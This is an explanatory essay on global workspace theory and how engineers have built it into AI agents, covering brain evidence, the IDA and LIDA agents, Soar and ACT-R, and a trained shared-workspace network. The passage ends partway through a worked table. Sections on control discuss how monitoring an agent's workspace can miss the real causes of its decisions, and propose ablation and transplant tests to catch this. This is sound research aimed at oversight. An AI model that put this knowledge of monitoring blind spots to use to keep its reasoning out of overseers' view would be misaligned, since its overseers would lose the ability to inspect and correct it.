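# Global workspace models as a guide to building capable and controllable AI agents

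## What global workspace theory says and why engineers borrowed it

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, in 1988. According to Baars, the brain runs many specialist processes in parallel and without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel, the global workspace, whose content all the specialists can use. Because the theory treats consciousness as an arrangement for moving information around a system, engineers can copy the arrangement without first settling what experience is, and they have done so since the 1990s. In 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported something like a workspace inside their language model Claude, which nobody had designed to have one. There is an ongoing debate over whether such a channel is what machines still need for general intelligence.

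### A narrow channel in a very large brain

Global workspace theory tries to explain why a brain with so much parallel capacity has such a small conscious part. People can hold about seven unrelated items in mind, and only about four if they cannot rehearse them. They can follow one of two stories played to separate ears, or one of two ball games shown on the same screen, but not both at once. *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) points out that a cheap calculator stores more numbers than a person can. Yet people recognise thousands of pictures that they saw once for five seconds each, and find the meaning of any of some 100,000 words in a fraction of a second. Specialist modules do this work in parallel and outside awareness, each handling one kind of task largely apart from the others.

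Baars's evidence came from contrastive analysis, his term for comparing versions of the same mental event with and without awareness. A reader who sees the word "set" after "tennis" understands it differently than after "tools", and doesn't notice the word's many other meanings. The reader also doesn't consciously label it a noun or a verb, though some process in the brain must do so for the sentence to make sense. Awareness seems to add the ability to combine information. Baars wrote that, as of 1997, no experiment had shown people combining two separate pieces of information they had taken in unconsciously, and much of the theory depends on this claim.

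Baars's answer to the puzzle is that the narrow channel can reach many unconscious specialists. People who hear one of their own spinal motor neurons firing over headphones can learn within half an hour to make it fire in drumrolls, with no idea how they do it. Awareness of the result is enough to recruit whichever specialists can change it. Baars compared the arrangement to a theatre, with a spotlight of attention on a small stage and a large audience of unconscious modules in the dark. Other unconscious systems backstage, which he called contexts, shape what appears on the stage but never appear on it themselves.

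The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne had already argued against the idea of a "Cartesian theatre", a single point in the brain where everything comes together. Baars agreed that there is no such point, and his own theatre metaphor does not require one because the audience is the modules.

### The debt to blackboard systems

Much of the theory originally came from computer science. *The conscious access hypothesis* traces the outline to 1959, when John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", commented on Pandemonium, Oliver Selfridge's model of a mind made of competing "demons". McCarthy suggested that what happens inside the demons might be the unconscious part of thought, and what they shout for one another to hear might be the conscious part.

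Blackboard systems followed in the 1970s. A blackboard system is a collection of specialised programs that communicate through a shared memory, the blackboard, instead of calling one another directly. In a speech recognition system, one program might propose syllables, another might use the syllables to propose words, and a third might use the words to propose phrases. Each program writes its proposals on the blackboard, where the others can build on them or contradict them.

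Baars cited this work openly. The University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009) reproduces passages from his 1988 book in which he describes the global workspace as an information exchange where specialised unconscious processors interact, and compares it to a classroom blackboard and a television station. He insists that a true distributed system has no central executive handing out tasks. Different processors take the lead for different jobs, so they need a common place to post their results. Elsewhere he credits the architecture to the groups around Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI who also modelled human problem-solving.

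A blackboard can hold many half-finished guesses at once, and Baars added a limit on capacity. *Mind the gap* describes the workspace as something like a blackboard with constraints: the modules can exchange information only through it, and content has to pass a threshold of importance to get in. The engineers who took up global workspace theory in the 1990s were therefore partly taking back an idea from their own field, with limited capacity added.

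### One perception, step by step

Consider a driver who is chatting with a passenger when a ball rolls out between two parked cars.

1. Visual modules register the ball's colour, outline and motion. Language modules parse the passenger's sentence, and others keep the driver's hands steady on the wheel. All of this happens at the same time, and the modules exchange information only along fixed or well-learned pathways. That separation has a use: as *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* explains, it lets the brain take in a massive amount of input in parallel.
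2. Several results are now candidates for the workspace, among them the end of the passenger's sentence, the ball, and the driver's plan to turn left at the lights. They compete. A strong or sudden signal has an advantage, and so does anything that bears on the driver's current goals.
3. The ball wins and enters the workspace. The passenger's sentence drops out half understood, and the driver may have to ask for it again.
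4. The content of the workspace goes to every module at once. This is the broadcast.
5. Each module uses the content in its own way. Motor modules lift the foot from the accelerator, speech modules produce "hang on", and memory supplies the fact that children run after balls. That fact is itself a new candidate for the workspace. It enters in turn, and the driver starts looking for a child.

The loop at the end is the main reason the theory appeals to engineers. One module's output becomes another's input through a general-purpose channel, so the system can respond even though no module contains a rule for balls, parked cars and children. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) draws the same circuit, from parallel modules through competition and a selection gateway to the workspace and back out.

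*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), an influential report, sets four conditions for a global workspace that can be checked in a machine. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) lists them. The system must have several specialised modules that can operate in parallel. It must have a workspace of limited capacity, with a bottleneck in the flow of information and a mechanism of selective attention. It must broadcast the contents of the workspace to all the modules. Its attention must depend on its current state, so that it can use the workspace to query one module after another during a complex task. The report uses these conditions, along with ten other indicators from various theories, to judge whether a machine might be conscious, but an engineer can also use the four as a list of parts to build.

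Part of the argument for a limited-capacity workspace is that it requires fewer connections. If each of *n* modules has to exchange information with every other, the system needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, or 45 for ten modules and 4,950 for a hundred. With a workspace, each module needs only one connection to the shared channel, so a hundred modules need a hundred connections. *A Case for AI Consciousness* quotes this kind of reasoning against pairwise schemes such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which become computationally demanding as they grow. The drawback of a workspace is that information that doesn't enter it doesn't reach the other modules.

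The conditions are also rather easy to meet. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a network of two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace, which is enough to satisfy the theory's functional criteria. Nobody would expect such a network to do anything clever, so meeting the conditions doesn't show that a system's workspace is useful.

### The neuronal workspace

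Baars described the workspace's function but said little about its mechanism. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache proposed a neural form of it, the global neuronal workspace, a network of pyramidal neurons whose long fibres connect distant regions of the cortex. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say the network extends throughout the brain but is denser in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal areas. When one representation wins the competition, the network amplifies it, sustains it and shares it across the cortex.

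The neural version makes predictions about timing that the theatre metaphor could not. A stimulus too weak for a person to notice should set off only a brief wave of activity in specialist areas. A stimulus that crosses the threshold should trigger ignition at around 250 milliseconds. Ignition is a sudden, self-amplifying rise in activity that spreads into prefrontal cortex and many other regions, and strengthens activity in the circuits that first picked up the stimulus. When experimenters present a stimulus exactly at threshold, it can cause ignition on some trials but not others, and the responses then fall into two clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average. Dehaene and Naccache cite a 2021 experiment by Sergent and colleagues that found this pattern.

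The best-known evidence for the capacity limit is inattentional blindness. Viewers counting the passes in a basketball film can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. In a related effect, the psychological refractory period, attending to one thing delays the perception of another by hundreds of milliseconds. Both effects fit a channel that takes one content at a time. They are weaker evidence for broadcast, because any theory that puts a bottleneck late in perception also predicts them. The case for broadcast depends much more on the recordings of ignition.

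### Access, experience and self-monitoring

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, what it is like to see red or to be in pain. Workspace theory is plainly a theory of access, but its readers disagree about whether it also explains experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* records the view that the theory leaves open why broadcast should come with experience at all. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes a stronger reading, on which a representation becomes an experience when it enters the workspace and everything outside the workspace happens without experience. Dehaene and Naccache hold the strongest view, that being conscious of something is its entering the workspace, "nothing more, nothing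 less". They expect the supposed further puzzle about experience to go away once scientists understand the processing in enough detail.

Engineers don't need to settle this dispute, because if a workspace helps a robot plan, it does so under either interpretation. For building agents, conscious access just means that information is available throughout the system.

Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider applied the idea to machines in the 2017 *Science* paper "What is consciousness, and could machines have it?" They distinguished three levels. C0 is unconscious processing, such as recognising a face or parsing a sentence. C1 is global availability, the capacity to select one piece of information and make it usable for whatever problem is at hand. C2 is self-monitoring, a system's capacity to gather information about itself, including how likely it is to succeed, whether it has just made a mistake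 and what it does not know. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI & Consciousness*, summarises the paper as arguing that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious, a conclusion that follows only if access is all there is to consciousness.

The distinction between C1 and C2 is useful even to someone who doubts the conclusion about cars. A machine might share a camera reading among all its modules yet have no estimate of whether the camera is working. Dehaene and Naccache think a really flexible system needs both C1 and C2, because it cannot send a problem to the right module without some model of what its modules can do.

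Two other theories of consciousness would lead an engineer to start with self-monitoring. According to Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and our belief that we are aware comes from that model. An engineer following this theory would build a component that tracks what the system is attending to, predicts where its attention will go next and helps to steer it. Graziano has called the theory "a foundation for engineering artificial consciousness", according to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025). In higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. Here the engineer would add a monitor that reads the system's own perceptual states and assesses which are reliable. Either component could be added to a workspace, and Lau, whom Schwitzgebel calls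 perhaps the leading scientific defender of higher-order theory, was willing to co-write the 2017 paper. Dehaene and Naccache, who defend the rival workspace theory, complain that both theories give researchers fewer concrete guidelines about what to look for inside a machine.

### How the theory stands as brain science

For a long time, each camp in consciousness research tested its own theory with its own methods. Mudrik et al. (2025) cite a study which found that knowing an experiment's methods is enough to predict which theory it will support. Adversarial collaborations are meant to break that habit. Rival theorists agree in advance on an experiment and on the results that would count against their theories, and neutral researchers then run the experiment.

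*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested the neuronal workspace theory against its best-known rival. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself as a unified whole, and locates it mainly at the back of the cortex. Of the 256 participants, 120 were in functional MRI scanners, 102 were under magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. They looked at clear, high-contrast pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each category had 20 items, shown in three orientations for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to spot two rare targets. In any block, only two of the four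 categories mattered to the task, and orientation never did, so the team could separate brain activity that goes with seeing from activity that goes with doing the task.

Workspace theorists predicted that prefrontal cortex would carry the content of what people saw, but it carried only some of it. Using signals from prefrontal electrodes, a classifier could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and over 95% for electrodes at the back of the brain. It could not tell which way a face was turned. Only MEG gave any sign of orientation in prefrontal cortex, at 35% accuracy against a chance level of 33%, and that signal may have leaked from regions further back. The team found no prefrontal trace of which particular face or object was on the screen, although participants had plainly seen all of these features.

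The prediction about timing did worse. According to workspace theory, prefrontal cortex should ignite briefly when a picture appears, go quiet while the picture stays, and ignite again when it vanishes, because a blank screen is new content. When the picture appeared, 123 of 655 prefrontal electrodes responded, but none of the 655 showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found the pair in ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. A looser, exploratory search found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but both came too early to fit the theory.

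The theorists had also predicted brief synchrony between prefrontal cortex and the areas specialised for faces or objects, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appears. Ferrante and colleagues did not find it using the measure everyone had agreed on beforehand, but they did find it using a different measure they tried afterwards. That is encouraging for the theory, though it is weaker evidence than a positive result on the agreed measure would have been. Integrated information theory did no better, since the sustained synchrony it requires at the back of the cortex was missing.

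Defenders of the workspace responded in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*. They stress the theory's successes, above all that visible pictures ignited prefrontal cortex within the predicted window even when they were irrelevant to the task. They also object that the participants saw every picture clearly, so the experiment never compared conscious with unconscious processing, which is the theory's central concern. The objection is fair, but it does little to explain the missing second burst, because a picture's disappearance also changes what a person is conscious of, and the theory predicted a response to it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* adds that insensitive instruments can't explain the result, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe the next test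 of the two theories, in monkeys and mice, in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

These results concern where and when the human brain broadcasts information. Ferrante and colleagues say that the computational core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that theorists could revise the anatomy and keep the core. Engineers copied only the core, so a missing burst of activity in prefrontal cortex is a poor reason to leave a shared channel out of a robot. The brain is also a weak reason to include one. Ferrante and colleagues do raise one possibility that may be useful to engineers, which is that prefrontal cortex broadcasts only abstract content, such as categories, and leaves the details where they are. If so, a machine whose workspace carries summaries would be closer to the biology than one that passes everything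 along.

### What a workspace has to prove in a machine

People who build workspaces into agents usually hope for capability, control or both. A capable agent succeeds at a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones that require several modules to work together. Baars's theory gives some reason to expect a workspace to help with this, since he held that the more novelty people meet, the more conscious involvement they need to learn and solve problems. An agent is controllable when people can see what it is about to do and why, and can change it in a way that lasts. A workspace is attractive for control because it gives people one small place to look. If everything that guides deliberate action passes through it, a person or program watching it receives what every module receives. Baars described something similar in people, whose unconscious processes check conscious content and interrupt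 it when they detect an error.

The theory also gives good reason to doubt that inspecting an agent's workspace will always show why it acted. Baars's contexts lie outside the workspace but influence what enters it, and he remarks that people rarely have much access to the reasons for what they do and often guess wrong when pressed. An agent built this way could produce a perfectly accurate record of its workspace while the cause of its decision was in a module that nobody was monitoring.

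Engineers can judge an agent's workspace by whether it adds capability and whether it makes the agent easier to inspect and correct. Testing capability requires a matched baseline, meaning a system with the same modules, training and computing power but no workspace. Otherwise, the gain may come from a bigger network or more data. For inspection and correction, being able to read the workspace is not enough, because a correction must also have a lasting effect on what the agent does.

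Researchers can test whether the workspace performs the function its builders attribute to it by ablation or by transplant. In ablation, they silence the workspace and see what the agent can no longer do. In a transplant, they replace the workspace's content with content recorded on a different input, then check whether the agent's behaviour follows the original input or the transplanted content. If the agent does just as well with its workspace silenced, it has been getting its information by another route, and anyone monitoring the workspace to control the agent was looking in the wrong place.

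## IDA and LIDA, workspace agents programmed by hand

From the late 1990s, Stan Franklin led a group at the University of Memphis that turned Baars's theory into working software. The US Navy paid for the first system, IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), which was built to find sailors their next posting. Its successor, LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent), is a much broader cognitive architecture that covers perception, several kinds of memory, emotion and action. The group wrote the modules and rules of both systems by hand, along with nearly all the knowledge the systems used.

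### A personnel officer in software

Sailors in the US Navy move to a new job at the end of each tour of duty. In the early 2000s, the Navy employed about 280 full-time detailers to arrange these moves. A detailer has to reconcile what the sailor wants with what the job requires and what Navy policy allows. Franklin (2003), in *IDA, a Software Agent Cognitive System*, gives an example of IDA doing this work. A sailor writes to ask for a job in the San Diego area, and about a dozen emails follow over a couple of months. The sailor asks for a job at the El Toro Marine base, and IDA refuses because the sailor is due for sea duty. The sailor asks to wait two weeks for the next list of vacancies, and IDA agrees. The sailor eventually accepts a post on a ship that operates out of San Diego.

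IDA ran on an ordinary workstation with access to Navy databases of personnel records and training schedules. Its only inputs were incoming emails and database records, and its only actions were sending emails and queries. Franklin's group built it from existing AI techniques. These included Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that finds analogies, and Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, which can retrieve a stored item from a partial or noisy cue. IDA's last step used Pattie Maes's behaviour nets, in which possible actions compete for selection. A global workspace connected these parts.

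### The LIDA cycle applied to one email

LIDA models all thinking as a series of short cycles. In each one, the agent takes in its situation, selects the part that most needs attention and chooses an action. Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011), in *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, estimate that one cycle takes a human 260 to 390 milliseconds. They based these working estimates on other laboratories' recordings of brain activity. Most of the experiments used very simple stimuli and required no memory recall, so a person reading a sailor's email would need longer. Cycles can overlap, which allows five to ten per second, as long as the agent broadcasts only one content at a time.

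The steps below use the El Toro request to show what each stage does. They follow LIDA's fuller design because IDA ran an earlier version of the cycle with fewer kinds of memory. The codelets named are illustrative.

1. Perception takes the first 80 to 100 milliseconds. Feature detectors pick out familiar elements of the message and pass activation, a number that measures current relevance, to nodes that stand for "request", "El Toro" and "shore job". The nodes with enough activation make up the percept.
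2. The percept enters a large working memory and acts as a cue to long-term memory, which returns the sailor's earlier emails, the record of recent tours and the policy on sea duty. Codelets, small programs that each do one job, link these pieces into a model of the situation: this sailor wants a job ashore and owes time at sea.
3. Other codelets, called attention codelets, each look for one kind of content in that model and gather it into a coalition, a bundle that competes as a unit. One collects the request and the policy it would break. Another collects the sailor's liking for San Diego and a vacancy on a ship there. A third collects the date on which the current tour ends.
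4. The coalitions compete in the global workspace, and the one with the most activation wins. Urgency, novelty and importance all add activation. Suppose that the policy conflict wins.
5. The agent broadcasts the policy conflict to every module, 200 to 280 milliseconds after the stimulus first appeared.
6. Action selection takes another 60 to 110 milliseconds. Procedural memory holds templates called schemes, each of which lists a context, an action, an expected result and a number for how reliably the action produces the result. Schemes that match the broadcast fill in their blanks with the details of the case, giving options such as "refuse and explain" and "search for sea jobs near San Diego". The agent selects one, here the refusal. It also starts a codelet that checks whether the expected result follows and tries to bring any failure into the workspace.
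7. Learning runs alongside action selection. The broadcast strengthens existing entries in several memories and adds new ones, including a record of the event itself.

LIDA's designers call the large working memory in step 2 "the Workspace". The name can mislead, because this memory holds far more than the agent can broadcast. It works as a blackboard, and the narrow channel of Baars's theory appears only at step 4.

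Choosing which job to offer takes more than one cycle. Franklin's group based this process on William James's 1890 theory of voluntary action, in which an idea that comes to mind stands unless something objects to it. One attention codelet proposes the San Diego ship. Another might object that the sailor asked for work ashore, and a third might support the proposal because it satisfies both the policy and the sailor's choice of city. Each must win the competition to have its idea broadcast, and the agent adopts a proposal once objections stop. Two rival proposals could alternate forever, so a proposer loses some activation each time the agent broadcasts its idea, a timekeeper codelet allows less time at each restart, and a monitoring process can force a choice. IDA could deliberate in this way, but the LIDA software that replaced it still could not by the early 2010s, and Franklin's group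 listed this among LIDA's main weaknesses.

### How Soar and ACT-R coordinate without a workspace theory

Soar and ACT-R, two older architectures, also model human cognition, but neither uses Baars's theory. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in the 1980s, and John Anderson led the development of ACT-R. Both run on production rules, which specify a step for the system to take when certain conditions hold.

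In Soar, a working memory that every rule can read serves as the workspace. All the rules whose conditions are met fire at once. Some propose operators, which are possible next steps, and others add preferences among the proposals. Soar then selects a single operator, and this step makes its decisions serial. A Soar agent doing the Navy's task could keep the sailor's request, the policy and every vacancy in working memory together, without any of them having to compete for entry. When the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar treats the deadlock as a new problem, works on it separately and saves the answer as a new rule.

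ACT-R is stricter. Each of its modules, for vision, memory, goals and so on, communicates through a buffer that holds one item. A central production system reads all the buffers and fires one rule at a time, which sends commands to the modules. The buffers are the closest thing to a workspace, but ACT-R does not broadcast their contents. Its memory module would search for the sea-duty policy only if a rule triggered the search, whereas LIDA sends the same content to every module and lets each respond. Anderson's group links the production system to the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to select actions. The group has acknowledged that the many direct connections between distant areas of cortex would be hard to explain if the basal ganglia were the only route between them.

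LIDA's processes run in parallel except at two serial bottlenecks, first when coalitions compete for the broadcast and later when schemes compete for action. The first bottleneck also affects what an agent can remember, because LIDA's episodic memory stores only events that it has broadcast. Soar's episodic memory stores snapshots of the whole working memory. If the date the sailor's tour ends was never broadcast, a LIDA agent would have no record of having seen it.

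Simple reaction times can't be used to choose between these designs, because a model without a broadcast can fit them about as well as a model with one. Madl and colleagues report that ACT-R allows 235 milliseconds in total, with 185 for perception and thought and 50 for movement. The total is 240 in the Model Human Processor, a simpler model from the 1980s, and LIDA's range starts at 260. The three models also divide the stages differently.

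### Tests by detailers and comparisons with human data

IDA is the only one of Franklin's systems known to have attempted a real job. Franklin wrote in 2003 that it was up and running and that Navy detailers had tested it to their satisfaction. He reported that detailers who watched it work typically nodded and said, "Yes, that's how I do it." Their expert approval is worth something, but it is reported by the system's maker. He does not report how often IDA and a detailer chose the same job, or how sailors fared afterwards. He also did not compare IDA with a matched baseline, so we can't tell from the detailers' approval whether the workspace helped.

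IDA appears to have worked, and its intended users liked it, but it is not clear that it ever went into service. The aim was to replace detailers completely, but Franklin does not claim in his article that IDA had replaced one or assigned a real sailor. His group called it a prototype and was already redesigning it. Under the new plan, each of more than 300,000 sailors would have their own agent, which would negotiate with agents for the Navy's commands until sailor and command both approved a match. A broker agent would then check the match against Navy policy. Franklin admitted that a single system of that size was impossible, and proposed dividing it into communities of 500 to 5,000 sailors with similar pay and skills.

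LIDA's tests were psychology experiments. The group built four small agents and compared each with published results from human subjects.

The first agent pressed a button when a light turned green. It took 283 milliseconds on average over 30 runs, compared with about 200 for adults. The group explains the difference by saying that people learn to anticipate the light, which the agent could not do. The comparison is a weak test because the group had set the agent's internal timings from human brain data. The task also gave the workspace very little to do, because there was only one light and two possible actions. A direct link from detector to button would have produced the same behaviour sooner.

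The second agent repeated a 1968 experiment by Alan Allport. A line jumps rapidly up a screen through twelve positions, and the viewer finds the speed at which all twelve seem to flicker together without moving. If awareness came in separate snapshots with no overlap, viewers who started slow and sped up should settle on a different speed from viewers who started fast and slowed down. Allport found no significant difference and concluded that awareness is continuous. LIDA's broadcasts are discrete, but content from one can persist into the next, so the agent also found only one such speed, at which the full sequence took 96 milliseconds. This result is better than the first because it shows that a discrete workspace is compatible with data that had seemed to rule one out. However, the group wrote the twelve line detectors and both responses into the agent by hand.

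The remaining agents modelled attention. In one task, a coloured cue appeared on one side of a screen, followed by a target on the same side or the other. The agent responded in 360 milliseconds on average when the sides matched and 380 when they differed, the same 20-millisecond difference found in people. The last agent reproduced the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets if it appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first.

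A blink of this kind is a success in a model of the mind but would be a fault in a product. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* notes that Franklin's machine missed information when it was distracted, and so was as bad at multitasking as people are. The Navy would not want a detailer that overlooked the second of two emails because they arrived close together. An agent that copies the capacity limit also copies its drawbacks, and none of the four experiments measured a benefit to offset them.

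### What the agents learned and what people wrote

The L in LIDA stands for "Learning", but the system learned very little. By the early 2010s, its designers had described how it should learn to recognise objects, remember events, acquire actions and direct its attention. They had programmed it to remember events, but had not checked this learning against human data. Their only code for learning actions dated from the IDA period, and they had not yet carried it over to LIDA. For perception, they were still working on a simulated infant vervet monkey that would learn its species' alarm calls, which they hoped would be a first step towards language. They said they had implemented and verified only a small part of the whole design.

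To make a LIDA agent do something new, a developer added an entry to a structured text file, specifying the situation in which the action applied, the action, the expected result and a starting activation. Franklin believed that the technology behind IDA could also automate the work of travel agents, bank loan officers and customer service staff, but that each new job would require "a considerable chore" of gathering and encoding knowledge. Although the architecture could be reused, this dependence on developers to prepare the system for every new field limits its claim to general capability. Soar and ACT-R also depend on rules written by people, but both had working methods for learning from success and failure, and Soar could write new rules for itself.

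### Control through legible rules

The same hand programming made these agents unusually easy to inspect. If a LIDA agent refused the El Toro request, an engineer could use its logs to see which coalition had won, which schemes matched the broadcast and which one the agent selected. If the refusal was a mistake because the policy had changed, the engineer could edit the relevant entry. The edit would last, because the agent had no later training that might undo it.

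In LIDA, however, the agent chooses its action after the broadcast and outside the workspace, so a supervisor who watched only the workspace would see the policy conflict but not why the agent refused instead of suggesting another job. LIDA also allows habitual actions, such as small corrections to a steering wheel, and alarms that trigger a response before any broadcast. Baars's theory leads us to expect hidden influences like these. They are less of a problem in LIDA than in a brain because a supervisor can also inspect the schemes and their activations.

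Even when each rule in an agent is easy to read, the agent's behavior can be hard to predict if many rules compete. For example, an engineer might raise the activation of the policy codelet so that the agent never again overlooks a policy rule, then find that it has stopped noticing deadlines. It is unclear how well a person could find and fix such a fault in a large agent, because neither the detailers' reported reactions nor the four experiments tested this.

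Much of this legibility also depended on the absence of learning. LIDA's design calls for the agent to add new entries to its memories on the slightest justification, keep the ones that prove useful and let the others fade. After a year, an agent would contain many entries that no person had written or read. A complete log of its broadcasts would still include everything that could have taught it a bad habit, because LIDA can learn only from what it broadcasts.

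### The defence of LIDA as a model of the mind

Defenders of these systems can fairly object that they were not meant only as products. From the start, Franklin wanted IDA both to automate the Navy's assignments and to model human cognition, and he valued it as a source of hypotheses for psychologists and neuroscientists to test. Ramamurthy, Baars and colleagues (2006), in *LIDA*, argue that most models in psychology explain one experiment at a time, and that the field also needs a "working model" that brings together findings from neuroscience, cognitive science and AI. On this view, an architecture can be useful before anyone finishes programming it, because its designers have to state how perception, memory and action fit together. The programme was also productive. In *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, Franklin, Madl and colleagues count about seventy-five papers on it, and work continued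 at Memphis until at least 2023, the date of Kugele's dissertation, *Embodied, Simulation-Based Cognition*, which Franklin supervised.

The reply explains why the group worked on reaction times and attentional blinks, but it doesn't show that the agents are capable. Ramamurthy and colleagues also say that working models address real-world problems, and the main evidence for that is still how the detailers received IDA. Franklin came to doubt that a workspace suits most of what people ask of AI. In an interview with Scientific American some years before his death in 2023, he said that the global workspace evolved to meet the needs of a body, as a way to learn quickly from experience and solve the problems of survival. He thought that an agent would need "kind of a life" of its own, perhaps as a robot, before those capacities became relevant.

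## A shared workspace trained inside a neural network

LIDA's designers had to write its modules by hand. A neural network can learn its modules from examples, but the modules still need to coordinate. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021; published at ICLR 2022) replaced the usual messages between pairs of modules with a few shared memory slots. The slots helped on several small tasks, most convincingly on questions about how objects relate to one another. There is much less evidence that they would help a large network.

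### Bengio's consciousness prior

Bengio's *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), a short proposal with no experiments, motivated the design. A prior is an assumption that designers build into a learning system before it sees any data. Bengio's assumption was that a conscious thought combines only a few variables and can still be true or useful. For example, a person can predict that a leaning pile of blocks will fall off a table even if they can't predict where each block will land. Predicting the whole scene pixel by pixel would be much harder. Bengio used "consciousness" in the sense of access and set experience aside.

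His proposed agent has a large unconscious state and a small conscious one:

*h*ₜ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)

*c*ₜ = *C*(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is what the agent observes at time *t*. The network *F* combines it with the previous unconscious state, *h*ₜ₋₁, to produce the current one, *h*ₜ, which holds nearly everything the agent then represents. A second network, *C*, selects a few elements from *h*ₜ to form the conscious state, or thought, *c*ₜ. The selection also depends on the previous thought, *c*ₜ₋₁, and on random noise, *z*ₜ, which lets the agent explore different thoughts from the same starting point. A third network checks earlier thoughts against later states so the agent can learn from its predictions.

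Bengio did not work out how to train *C*. If training rewarded only accurate predictions, *C* would settle on facts that are trivial to predict, and he left open what else to reward.

*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), which Bengio wrote with Anirudh Goyal, connects the assumption to the structure of the world by proposing that each dependency between high-level concepts involves only a few of them. Whether a dropped cup breaks depends on the cup and the floor, and hardly at all on anything else in the room. If most important dependencies have this form, a small working memory does little harm and may push a learner to describe the world through such dependencies. The paper suggests that evolution may have limited human working memory in a way that has this effect.

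### Competing modules that communicated in pairs

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues had already built a network of competing modules in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019). They reasoned that two balls move separately until they collide, so a network should model them with separate modules that interact only occasionally. An ordinary recurrent network, which updates one large state at every time step, has to learn this separation. To model five fully independent processes, it would have to set four-fifths of its connections to exactly zero.

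In the 2019 design, each module compares its own state with the current input, and only the few modules with the strongest match update their states. Each of these active modules then reads from all the others, including inactive ones that may hold useful context. This limits how many modules are active at once, but the design has no shared channel. Each active module takes its own mixture of the other modules' states, so two of them can act on quite different information. The shared workspace replaced this direct reading between modules.

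### Writing to the slots and broadcasting them

The workspace uses attention, the standard way parts of a transformer exchange information. A receiver produces a query, a list of numbers that specifies what information is relevant to it. Each sender produces a key, which specifies what kind of information it has, and a value, which is the information itself. The better a sender's key matches the query, the more of its value the receiver takes in.

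Suppose a network has *n* modules and *m* slots. The matrix *R* has one row for each module's current state, and the matrix *M* has one row for each slot's current content. Each stage of processing has four steps.

1. The slots produce queries and the modules compete to answer them. The result is a proposed update, *U*:

   *U* = softmax((*M W*₁)(*R W*₂)ᵀ / √*d*) *R W*₃

The network learns the matrices *W*₁, *W*₂ and *W*₃, which turn slot contents into queries and module states into keys and values. The raised T swaps the rows and columns of the keys, so that multiplying the queries by them gives a match score for every slot with every module. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the length of a key, keeps the scores moderate. Softmax turns each slot's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so one module can gain influence over a slot only if others lose some.

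2. In the stricter version of the competition, only the *k* modules with the highest scores can write. The others get a weight of zero.

3. The slots combine the update with their old content:

   *M*′ = *G* × tanh(*U*) + *H* × *M*

*M*′ is the new content. *G* and *H* are gates, sets of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the modules' inputs and the old slots. *G* controls how much of the update enters, and *H* controls how much old content stays. Tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1, and the multiplications are element by element.

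4. The slots broadcast to all the modules, including those that did not write:

   *R*′ = *R* + softmax((*R W*₄)(*M*′ *W*₅)ᵀ / √*d*) *M*′ *W*₆

This time the modules produce the queries and the slots produce the keys and values, with three more learned matrices. *R*′ holds the modules' new states. Each module processes its new state separately, and then the next stage begins.

In a transformer, each position in the input, such as one patch of an image, counts as a module, and each layer is a stage. The network learns all these matrices from its errors on the task, which gives a practical answer to Bengio's question about what to reward. Training all the modules together also means they can develop a common code, whereas a workspace that joins separately trained sensory modules needs a way to translate between them.

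The slots' current content produces the queries, so what is already in the workspace influences what enters next. This is the state-dependent attention that Butlin and colleagues require of a global workspace. The broadcast is less uniform than the one Baars described, because each module takes its own mixture of the slots. Two modules receive exactly the same content only if there is a single slot.

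### Five modules and two slots

Goyal and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car. The version below uses five modules, two slots and invented scores to show the arithmetic. The modules track lane position, steering, loud sounds, junctions and the car ahead. Only the two highest-scoring modules for each slot can write to it. In this example, the car ahead brakes hard and its tyres screech.

| | Lane position | Steering | Loud sounds | Junctions | Car ahead |
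|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1, score | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Slot 1, weight | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Slot 2, score | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Slot 2, weight | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |

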